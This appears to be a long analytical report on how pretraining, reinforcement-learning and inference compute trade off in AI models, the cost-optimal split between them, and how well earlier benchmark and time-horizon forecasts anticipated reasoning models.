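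The closest thing to a joint plot of leading models is in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), from a fellowship project at MIRI's governance team. It plots training compute against output tokens and colours each cell by the average of its five best scores. Cells of the same colour form rough L shapes. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ to reach the same score. The plot uses total training compute, so it cannot separate pretraining from reinforcement learning.

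### Where the exchange rates come from

Ord's RL and inference slopes come from reasoning models, but the evidence for the link to pretraining comes from two studies that predate o1. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and the boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns only by playing against itself and searches through possible continuations before each move. Jones then had snapshots of the networks play 1,024 games per pair and used the results to give each snapshot an Elo rating.

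Jones then varied the search at playing time from 1 to 512 positions, whereas training had used 64. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a player keep the same rating with about 15 times less compute at playing time, until the search was down to a single position. Jones had expected compute at playing time to be much "cheaper" than training compute. Jones suggests the exchange is nearly equal because a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

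Jones's players had no pretraining, and all their training compute went into reinforcement learning (RL). The study therefore compares RL compute with inference compute in a small game, and applying its result to the pretraining of language models is a considerable extrapolation.

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) of Epoch AI repeated the Hex analysis with Jones's data and code. They found that among weak players, a tenfold saving in training compute took about 40 times more inference compute. Among strong players, the same saving took only about five times more, and at perfect play no trade-off remained. The figure of 40 is far from Jones's 15 for the same game, perhaps because Villalobos and Atkinson fitted S-shaped curves to a subset of networks that grew in one particular way.

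They also studied other ways to exchange the two kinds of compute, counting only the range over which the rate was better than 6 to 1:

| Technique | Largest range in training compute | Largest range in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 times | 5 times |
| Removing unimportant parameters and retraining | about 10 times | about 10 times |
| Search in Hex | 40 times | 40 times |
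| Many attempts, few of which can be submitted | 10 times | 28 times |
| Many attempts with cheap checking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The last row comes from extrapolating a fitted curve over twice the range of its data, and Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in it. They give no figures for chain-of-thought reasoning, which reasoning models depend on, because little data existed and people mostly either used it or didn't.

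For language tasks that need no specialised facts, they estimated that, in general, using 10 to 100 times more inference compute could cut training compute by a factor of ten. For tasks that require step-by-step reasoning, using 100 to 1,000 times more could cut it by a factor of 100. They also found that curves of equal score bend at the ends. A player can't search fewer than one position, so inference compute has a minimum. Near perfect play, a larger network could not reach the highest ratings without a larger search. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* says the trade-off works only within a limited range, often a few factors of ten.

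In 2024, Snell and colleagues made the case for language models directly in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They showed that a smaller model with more compute at answering time can outperform a larger one, according to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026). Snell and colleagues started from existing models, so their result gives no rule for dividing a budget before pretraining begins.

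The newest estimate uses test results from the reasoning era. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and averaged the ten best scores at each answer length. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models with about 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute needed 1.6 million output tokens, and models with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 factors of ten (about 25 times), but the token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Most compute figures for closed models are estimates, and models with more training compute may also have had better post-training.

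Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a one-for-one rate, in which doubling training compute makes up for halving inference compute. They attribute this rate to Villalobos and Atkinson, most of whose estimates require more than doubling inference compute to make up for halving training compute.

| Source | Setting | Inference increase worth ten times the training compute |
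|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex | 15 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Hex, weak and strong players | 40 times and 5 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Language tasks | 10 to 100 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Assumed | 10 times |
| Ord | Language models | 32 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla | GPQA Diamond, from the token counts | 14 times |

### Checking the chain

Ord cites both Jones and Villalobos and Atkinson for the figure of 1,000 times, but Jones's rate gives much less. If ten times the training compute is worth 15 times the inference compute, then 100 times is worth 15², or 225 times. The equivalent increase in RL compute, which has twice as many factors of ten, is about 51,000 times instead of 1,000,000. The slopes for pretraining, inference and RL compute become roughly 2.4 to 2 to 1. Ord's 1,000 is at the top of the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave for reasoning tasks. In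 *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, he had earlier judged ten times the inference to be worth between three and ten times the pretraining. At those rates, 100 times more pretraining is worth from 100 to 10,000 times more inference, and 1,000 is the middle of that range on a log scale.

Benchmark slopes from earlier analyses also suggest a lower figure. GPQA Diamond scores rose about 12 points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained about 10 points for each tenfold increase in answer length. On MATH Level 5, the corresponding gains were 17 and 19 points. These slopes put the ratio of p to t between 0.9 and 1.2, close to Jones's 1.18 and below Ord's 1.5. The pretraining slopes come from many developers' models and may be too flat, which would make this ratio too low. On tests like these, a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute is probably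 equivalent to increasing inference compute a few hundred times, and possibly 1,000 times.

The last part of the argument is even weaker, because it depends on an RL slope that Epoch AI thinks has probably improved since o3. If the slope has doubled, the 1,000,000 falls to 1,000. The slope may be low partly because answers grow longer as a model trains. If answer length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times as much RL compute allows only 10 times as many steps.

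### The cheapest mix

Suppose a company expects a fixed number of questions over a model's life and wants the best score for its money. Let S_P, S_R and S_T be its total spending on pretraining, reinforcement learning and answering questions. As long as prices are fixed, each kind of compute is proportional to the money spent on it, so the formula becomes

log-odds = constant + p log₁₀ S_P + r log₁₀ S_R + t log₁₀ S_T

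One more dollar of pretraining raises the log-odds in proportion to p ÷ S_P, and the same holds for the other two. If one of these ratios is higher than the others, the company can do better by moving a dollar there. At the best mix they are equal:

p ÷ S_P = r ÷ S_R = t ÷ S_T

Spending therefore splits in proportion to the slopes. With slopes of 3, 2 and 1, half goes to pretraining, a third to inference and a sixth to reinforcement learning. The cheapest way to reach a chosen score splits spending in the same proportions.

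Prices and the number of questions affect only the constant, so they do not change the split. A company with $600 million would spend $300 million on pretraining, $200 million on inference and $100 million on reinforcement learning. If it expects a billion questions, it can spend 20 cents on each answer. If it expects ten billion, it would keep the same split and spend 2 cents on each answer, which cuts the odds to a quarter.

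With Jones's rate, the shares are 44% for pretraining, 37% for inference and 19% for reinforcement learning (RL). Doubling Ord's RL slope and keeping the other slopes gives 43%, 29% and 29%. With Ord's original slopes, spending on RL compute should be a third of spending on pretraining. DeepSeek spent a far smaller fraction on RL for R1, and xAI may have spent a larger one for Grok 4, if its chart shows RL compute equal to pretraining compute.

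### Larger models cost more per token

The derivation's biggest error is assuming that every model uses the same compute per token. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* treats compute per token as proportional to model size when texts are short. Developers who follow the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 result that recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, increase parameters and training tokens together. As Gundlach and colleagues note, a model ten times larger then takes 100 times the pretraining compute. Ten times the pretraining compute therefore means about 3.2 times the compute per token. Villalobos and Atkinson found a similar relation in published language models, where the compute for one inference is usually close to the square root of the training compute.

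Larger models don't necessarily make up for this with shorter answers. In tests by Laber and colleagues, larger models solved harder problems than smaller ones but used about as many tokens per problem.

If score depends on the number of tokens written, a company that increases pretraining compute tenfold with the same inference budget has to shorten its answers by a factor of 3.2, because a larger model uses more compute per token. The shorter answers lower the score by one doubling, which cuts pretraining's slope from 3 to 2. The best split is then 40% pretraining, 40% inference and 20% reinforcement learning. A larger model also uses more compute to generate its practice answers during reinforcement learning, and applying the same correction there reduces pretraining to a third of the total.

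A developer can avoid part of the extra cost by training a smaller model on more text. Roberts and colleagues worked out how far to go. Their formula for a model's error has separate terms for the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the number of attempts k at each question:

error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + G ÷ k^γ

E is the error that remains however much compute the developer uses, and the other constants are fitted to test results. The developer has one compute budget for training, 6ND, and another for answering, 2Nk, so a smaller model (lower N) gets both more training tokens (D) and more attempts (k).

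Roberts and colleagues fitted this to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. In one comparison, every model had 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute and the same inference budget, which allowed about 27 attempts for a 37-million-parameter model and one for a 901-million-parameter model. On multi-step arithmetic questions, the small model solved 57.9% and the large one 18.4%. The small models trained on extra text scored highest on all eight tests, and still did so on the three tests for which the researchers fine-tuned the models.

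The experiment counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes a perfect checker. Its models are also thousands of times smaller than leading ones, and on one school science test neither kind solved even 0.2% of the questions. But the experiment shows that the joint formula is incomplete. Two models with the same P, one large and briefly trained and the other small and trained for longer, will respond differently as T grows. A better formula would replace P with N and D.

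For some time, developers have been training smaller models on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Meta trained the smallest Llama 2 model on about 290 tokens per parameter, 14 times the recommended ratio. Ruiloba Portilla finds that model sizes are shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the size the rule recommends for the compute used.

Other departures from the formula also change the split. The number of questions is not fixed, because a better model attracts more of them. A company that builds several releases on one base model, as DeepSeek did with V3, spreads the pretraining cost over all of them and can afford to spend more on pretraining. The slopes also depend on the task. On questions about obscure facts, t and r are close to zero, so nearly all the money should go to pretraining or a search tool.

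### Do the slopes stay fixed?

The formula is additive, which means that each kind of compute adds the same number of doublings whatever the amounts of the other two. The main evidence against this is the chess study, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, which found that reinforcement learning helps models with more pretraining more. The researchers trained 36 combinations of pretraining and RL compute and fitted

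score = f(pretraining error) + g × log₁₀(R ÷ R_ref)

where R_ref is a fixed amount of RL compute chosen for reference. The RL slope g rose with the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84, and slightly with model size. The slope also rose in their mathematics experiment, which used versions of a language model saved at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion pretraining tokens.

However, the study measured scores in percentage points, and an additive formula in log-odds also makes points rise faster for stronger models. Doubling the odds raises a score of 5% to 9.5% and a score of 30% to 46%. This effect could account for some of the increase in g. The researchers left out the easiest and hardest puzzles to avoid scores near the ceiling, but the relationship is still curved at low scores.

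The best split of compute is a cleaner test of the additive formula because it is the same whether scores are in points or log-odds. With p three times r, the formula implies that reinforcement learning should get 25% of training compute at every budget. In the chess study, the fitted formula gives a best share of about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter one, each at the budget where that size becomes the best choice. Their average is surprisingly close to the share implied by Ord's slopes, which come from OpenAI's charts rather than chess. But the share in the chess study rises with the budget, which is inconsistent with the additive formula.

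A falling pretraining slope could produce that rise even if reinforcement learning helped every model equally. Researchers often use a power law to describe how a model's error in predicting text falls with compute, and an S-shaped curve to convert that error into accuracy, as Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe. Gundlach and colleagues use this power law:

error = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

C is pretraining compute, and each tenfold increase in it shrinks the second term by 30%. If log-odds rise in proportion to the fall in error, each tenfold increase adds 30% less to them than the one before. If the first adds three doublings, the next adds 2.1 and the one after that adds 1.5. A constant p is therefore a reasonable approximation over one or two factors of ten, but a poor one over Ord's longer chains.

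The formula fails for a model trained without reinforcement learning. Its R is zero, so log₁₀ R is minus infinity and the predicted score is 0%, but ordinary chat models score much higher. We can solve the problem by replacing log₁₀ R with log₁₀(1 + R ÷ R₀), where R₀ is the amount of RL compute at which the effect becomes noticeable, though R₀ must then be estimated too.

Whether longer answers help models not trained to reason depends on how the models use the tokens. Step-by-step prompting makes answers about ten times as long. Davidson and colleagues estimated that its gains were mostly equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by less than 2 for Anthropic's models, but by more than 9 on several tests for Google's. Ord's slopes imply a multiplier of about 4.6 (10^(2/3)) for a reasoning model, which lies between these estimates. The lower estimates fit the view that a model needs training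 to benefit fully from long answers. If so, RL compute raises t.

With many checked attempts, the interaction reverses. In Yue and colleagues' experiment on competition problems, reinforcement learning multiplied a model's odds of success by 3.5 with a single attempt but cut them by a fifth with 256. An additive formula would give the same change in odds in both cases. The chess study had a similar result with 16 attempts. Its larger models hardly improved during reinforcement learning and sometimes got slightly worse, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

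RL compute therefore seems to increase the value of one long answer and reduce the value of many checked attempts, so a single T cannot represent both effects. A developer whose users have a reliable checker, such as a test suite for a program, may do better with less RL than Ord's slopes suggest.

In another test, Ruiloba Portilla compared how many points two open OpenAI models, released on the same day, gained from longer answers. gpt-oss-120b took about nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b. The larger model tended to gain more on hard benchmarks and the smaller one more on easy ones. An additive formula in log-odds would produce this pattern with the same t for both models, because the smaller model is on the flat bottom of its curve on hard tests and the larger one is near the flat top on easy tests.

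On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points per tenfold increase in tokens, which is too large a difference for that explanation. If t is the same for both models, a ratio that large requires the smaller model to score below about 5% or above 95%. If it scored in between, either t differs between the models or the ratio is noise, which is possible because each slope comes from only two data points.

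### Why outsiders cannot fit the formula

Users can measure t for any released model by changing the effort setting, but p and r are much harder to estimate because developers rarely disclose P and almost never disclose R. Epoch AI's first estimate of the RL compute for R1-Zero was about 100 times too high. At Ord's slope, an error of that size in R is the difference between a score of 50% and one of 80%.

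Accurate figures would not be enough to separate the three effects, because companies tend to increase all three kinds of compute together. Suppose that each new release has 10 times the pretraining compute, 100 times the RL compute and 10 times the tokens of the one before. Ord's slopes predict 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 doublings of the odds per release. If p were 1 and r were 2, the formula would predict 1 + 4 + 2, which is also 7, so both sets of slopes would fit every past release equally well. But if a new model had 10 times the pretraining compute of a model that scored 50%, with nothing else changed, Ord's slopes would predict a score of 89% and the alternative 67%.

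Better data and algorithms make this worse, because they raise a by an unknown amount each year. If Ho's best guess is right and they cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of ten each year, they raise scores as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, or about three doublings. If pretraining compute also grows about fourfold a year, which is 1.8 doublings, scores rise by 4.8 doublings' worth. An analyst who plots scores against pretraining compute alone would credit that whole gain to the 1.8 doublings and calculate a slope of about 8, when the true slope is 3. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given level on one index of model ability fell by a median factor of 73 a year. A different average gave a factor of 32,000, which dropped to 27 when one outlying level was left out. Any correction for progress over time is therefore very uncertain.

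Ruiloba Portilla names scarce data as the main limitation. Sorting public test results by training compute, answer length and release date leaves few in each group. Averaging only the best models in each group also favours groups with more models, since they have more chances to include a very good one.

The mathematics experiment in the chess study suggests how a leading developer could separate the effects of p and r without pretraining a series of models. The developer could run reinforcement learning on versions of its own base model saved during a single pretraining run, and vary T with almost no extra compute. This method would not show the effect of model size, which stays fixed throughout the run. Outsiders can't use it on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released even the final base models.

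## Whether earlier forecasts missed the gains

Outsiders cannot fit the joint formula, so published forecasts of benchmark scores have relied on simpler inputs. Some researchers predicted a model's score from its training compute, and others predicted the best score any model would reach by a certain date. A few predicted no scores but warned that techniques for improving a finished model would bring large gains. Reasoning models tested each kind of forecast differently.

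### Fitting scores to compute

In January 2024, David Owen published *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* He fitted curves to results from eleven kinds of model, whose training compute varied by a factor of about 100,000. He tested the forecasts by fitting the curves to smaller models and extending them to models with ten times the compute. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, the predicted average score was off by 6 percentage points. Predictions for individual tasks were off by 18 points on average.

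Owen pooled models from different families, although families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, built a method around that difference. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The scores were so strongly correlated that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation, and the first number alone captured nearly 80%. Calling these numbers S, their method has two steps:

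S = θ × log(compute) + ν

score on a new test = σ(β × S + α)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve. Each family has its own θ and ν, which describe how well it uses compute, and all families share α and β. Within a family, the first of the three numbers rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models that had used no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. They tried it on four tasks that other researchers had said models suddenly become able to do at large scale. Its mean squared error was much lower than that of predictions from FLOP alone. They also used models that scored more than ten points lower than GPT-4 to predict GPT-4's results on two tests of AI agents.

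They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and promised to check them against later models. The check covered 20 models released by 1 September, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the curves still fit. OpenAI released o1-preview eleven days later, so the check did not include it.

The method counted only pretraining tokens, because instruction tuning usually adds a small fraction of the data, and it tested models with basic prompting, such as a few worked examples. Two weeks after o1-preview came out, Ruan and colleagues added a list of limitations, in which they wrote that fine-tuning and heavier use of inference compute remained to be studied. Leaving out later training was reasonable for the models they had, but it would not have been for R1.

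Strictly speaking, o1 does not refute their method, because the second step predicts some test scores from others. Someone could still measure o1 on the eight standard tests and predict its score on a ninth. The relation between tests may have changed, since reasoning training raises mathematics scores far more than factual recall, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of the relation before and after.

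### How far reasoning models fall from the line

The simplest check uses Epoch AI's trend for GPQA Diamond, in which scores rise 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. A line with that slope through Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 51%, predicts about 38% for a model with DeepSeek-V3's compute. V3 scored 59.1% in DeepSeek's own tests, 21 points above the line, and R1 scored 71.5%, about 32 points above it. The miss for V3 is close to Owen's average error for a single task, but the miss for R1 is well beyond it.

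OpenAI has not disclosed o1's compute, so we can only calculate backwards from its score. The line reaches that score, 77.3%, at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 155 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

METR's time horizon allows a similar check that includes o3. As *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains, METR measures the length of each of 228 software tasks by the time a professional engineer needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The LessWrong post *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* compares METR's horizons with Epoch's compute estimates. Across four GPT models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, each tenfold increase in compute came with a horizon about 3.2 times as long. The table extends that trend to later models, starting from GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes and compute of 2.1 × 10²⁵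 FLOP. Its compute figures and measured horizons come from an Epoch AI table.

| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Horizon on the GPT trend | Measured horizon | Measured ÷ trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 minutes | 18 minutes | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 minutes | 27 minutes | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 6.1 minutes | 19 minutes | 3 |
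| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 6.8 minutes | 56 minutes | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 9.6 minutes | 137 minutes | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 27 minutes | 110 minutes | 4 |

Epoch's compute figure for R1 includes an early estimate of the reinforcement learning compute that was much too high, but a lower figure would barely change the row. The figure for GPT-5 is very uncertain, ranging from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On this trend, o1's horizon of 39 minutes would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, and o3's 91 minutes about 5.5 × 10²⁷. The 10²⁷ figure is at the top of the rough range for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two years after o1-preview.

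The reasoning models and the ordinary ones are all far above the trend. V3's horizon was nine times what its compute implied, and reasoning training raised the ratio only to twelve in R1. The uncertainty ranges for V3 (9 to 34 minutes) and R1 (13 to 51 minutes) overlap so much that R1's gain on this measure could be noise. The gap is clearer for the OpenAI models. GPT-4o's horizon was 9 minutes, with a range of 4 to 18, and o3's range starts at 46 minutes.

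The compute-based fits greatly underpredicted the gains from reasoning on GPQA Diamond and, for OpenAI's models, on long software tasks. They had already begun to fail before reasoning models arrived.

### Trends over time

A forecaster can ignore compute and extend the trend in the best score over time. Epoch AI tested whether such a trend held on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch AI kept the 17 that set a new record. It then compared a single straight line through those records with two lines that meet at a breakpoint.

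Two lines fitted the record better than one, with the best breakpoint at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it, a speed-up that Epoch rounds to 90%. The 90% interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is 1.3 to 3.1. When Epoch resampled the data, two lines beat one about 80 to 90% of the time, depending on the statistical criterion. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration of 40%, which Epoch dates to October 2024.

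A forecaster who extended the old rate from GPT-4 Turbo's 127.3 points in April 2024 would have expected a record of about 133 when the full o1 was released that December. o1 scored 142.3, a level the old trend would have reached about 13 months later. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 with a score of 154, the old trend was 13 points too low, a gap of about 19 months at the old rate.

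Epoch says the break roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but its interval for the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending more than three weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview. The method may partly explain the mismatch. It requires the two lines to meet, so a sudden jump in late 2024 could look like an earlier, gentler bend. Gains may also have sped up before o1-preview. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a non-reasoning model that Epoch dates to May 2024, scored four points above the earlier trend, though that is within the uncertainty of its score. Epoch also did not test a smooth exponential curve, which would need no breakpoint.

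### Scored forecasts

The best record of what people expected is a survey about 2025 by AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that most of the 421 respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, and that half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The survey opened after o1-preview came out, and AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* notes that OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was still running.

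| Benchmark | Best score at the time | After o3's announcement | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

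The median forecaster was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some forecasters who expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified argued that reasoning models were especially well suited to its coding tasks. On Cybench, many thought companies would hesitate to report high scores because these might draw scrutiny of their models' hacking ability. The RE-Bench result is less reliable than the others because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro's score on only five of the seven tasks.

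Forecasters who expected very advanced AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The first group still underestimated scores on two benchmarks, and their enthusiasm led them to overestimate scores on another.

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by the middle of that year. The best result was 74.5%, according to the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which calls progress on the benchmark "surprisingly slow".

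People who knew about reasoning models therefore forecast the next year's benchmarks fairly well, with errors in both directions. The survey suggests that forecasters can adjust quickly once a new method is public, because o3's announcement alone raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. It is not evidence that anyone foresaw o1. The same groups are running a survey for 2026, described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, but its questions can't be scored until the year is over.

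### Warnings before September 2024

Several researchers had expected large gains from methods other than pretraining. In 2023, both Davidson and colleagues and, separately, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated the size of such gains but gave no dates for them, and neither group described a training method like o1's.

In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves for models that answered directly, models prompted to reason step by step, and models that also took a majority vote among several answers. They predicted that, as models improved, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning would grow much more than the benefit of voting. o1's results fit this pattern, because a vote among 64 answers added less than a point on GPQA Diamond. But the prediction was about prompting, with no new training.

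The most explicit warning came in June 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He used "unhobbling" to mean removing obstacles that stop a model from using abilities it already has. Step-by-step prompting and access to tools were past examples, and he expected longer thinking to be another. Models of the time could use a few hundred tokens on a problem, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. If they could learn to use millions, that would be more like months of work.

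Aschenbrenner also estimated the size of the gain. Drawing on research on board games, he suggested that 10,000 times more compute at answering time might help as much as 1,000 times more pretraining compute, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At that rate, answers 30 times as long, like those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would equal about 13 times the pretraining compute. That is close to Ho and Berg's central estimate for the whole gain from reasoning. The agreement is partly luck, because their estimates vary widely, but his forecast had the right order of magnitude.

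He was vaguer about timing. He expected unhobbling, together with more compute and better algorithms, to turn chatbots into something like a remote worker by about 2027, but he did not say when longer thinking would arrive. A reader in August 2024 could have learned from these sources that a jump was plausible and might match the gain from ten times more compute, but could not have used them to forecast a 65-point rise in AIME scores the following month. These sources are also weaker evidence of foresight than a scored survey would be, because it is easy to find warnings that came true and forget those that did not.

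### What the compute fits can claim

Defenders of the compute fits can say that they answer a narrower question, namely what more compute would achieve with the methods of the time. A common way to express this is

ability = F(A × C)

where C is training compute and A is a multiplier for the quality of the methods. A fit to models of one period estimates F while A stays roughly the same. When a developer finds a better method, A rises and the model lands above the old curve. Analysts call the rise in A algorithmic progress. On this view, o1 is no more a failure of the fit than a more efficient engine is a failure of a formula relating fuel to distance. The Llama 3.1 models, which Meta trained in much the same way, did follow the GPQA Diamond line reasonably well.

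The objection is that a forecaster needs to know A, the term for algorithmic progress, in advance, but the usual method calculates it afterwards from the size of the miss. If analysts attribute every miss to algorithmic progress, no result could count against the fit. The fit can be used to forecast only if A grows at a steady rate estimated beforehand.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that A grew by a factor of about 3.5 a year, using a method that includes the effects of post-training. OpenAI launched o1 four months after GPT-4o, and at that rate effective compute would have grown by a factor of 1.5. That would add about 2 points on GPQA Diamond. Adding the 1 point for o1's extra training compute gives 3 points, but the measured gain was 27.

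The rate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37 times a year. On the GPQA Diamond line, the two ends of that interval differ by 15 points after one year, more than the effect of a tenfold increase in compute.

Over several years, jumps like o1's may average out to a roughly steady rate. A compute fit is therefore more useful for comparing models built with similar methods, or for projecting several years ahead, than for predicting how good the next model will be. Most people had that last use in mind, and the objection holds for it.

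### Newer forecasts from compute

Whitfill and colleagues made the most developed recent attempt to estimate how fast METR's time horizon would grow if companies could no longer increase their compute so quickly. Their argument has three steps.

They first assume that the time horizon depends on A × C, as in the formula above. They then assume that researchers improve A mainly by running experiments, which also take compute, so that A eventually grows in proportion to the compute used on experiments. Finally, they observe that both the time horizon and OpenAI's total research compute grew at steady exponential rates up to 2025. This can happen only if the horizon follows a power law, and the result is

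growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + k) × growth rate of research compute

The exponent γ measures how much the horizon lengthens with training compute when methods stay fixed, and k measures how much experiments improve the methods. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The power law was tested on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, whose members differ mainly in compute. Most of the time horizons were estimated from benchmark scores instead of by running METR's tasks. One shared exponent explained about 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after a correction for the balance between model size and training data. The exponent was about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

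The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. This slowdown delays a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. There are hints in the data on the largest models that returns to compute also diminish. If they do, the delay for a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

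The model has no separate term for reinforcement learning. It counts RL compute as ordinary training compute and includes any extra benefit in A. Its exponent comes from two model families without reasoning training. With that exponent, o1's horizon, which was 4.3 times GPT-4o's, would take about 25 times GPT-4o's effective compute. At 3.5 times a year, that is more than two and a half years of algorithmic progress.

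The argument also depends on the horizon having grown at a constant rate, but Epoch AI found that growth sped up by 40% in late 2024. If that speed-up came from reasoning training and continues, the horizon will grow faster than the model predicts for any given path of compute. If it came from the early phase of RL scaling, when scaling up took little compute, growth could return to the old rate or fall below it. The model also assumes that AI systems will not speed up research on algorithms without more compute, which Whitfill and colleagues call contestable.

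Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* counts RL compute directly, comparing o1-preview, o1 and o3 on competitive programming and the AIME. Each model was better than the last by about one standard deviation, apparently on the scale of differences between people. o3 used ten times o1's compute, and according to the post, o1 plausibly had about ten times the effective RL compute of o1-preview. The post concludes that a tenfold increase improves performance by about one standard deviation, with "big error bars". However, these were probably increases in RL compute with pretraining unchanged. RL was probably still a small share of total compute, so the result does not show the effect of a tenfold increase in the total.

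The LessWrong post *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* found that, across all the models it covered, ten times the compute came with horizons five times as long. It used this to predict that tasks of about two and a half months would need some 10³¹ FLOP. A later commenter, apparently the post's author, no longer considers the data relevant, because horizons have grown faster since reasoning models appeared and Epoch lacks accurate compute figures for the leading closed models. Another commenter objects to adding pretraining and RL compute together, because nobody knows the best ratio between them. A third expects the slopes to change once RL compute matches pretraining compute, and thinks the new trends will become visible only in 2026 and 2027.

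Uncertainty in the measured horizons limits what any of these forecasts can establish. In Epoch's table, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval from 109 to 1,225 minutes. Under the exponent from Whitfill and colleagues, that elevenfold range corresponds to a factor of about 200 in compute.
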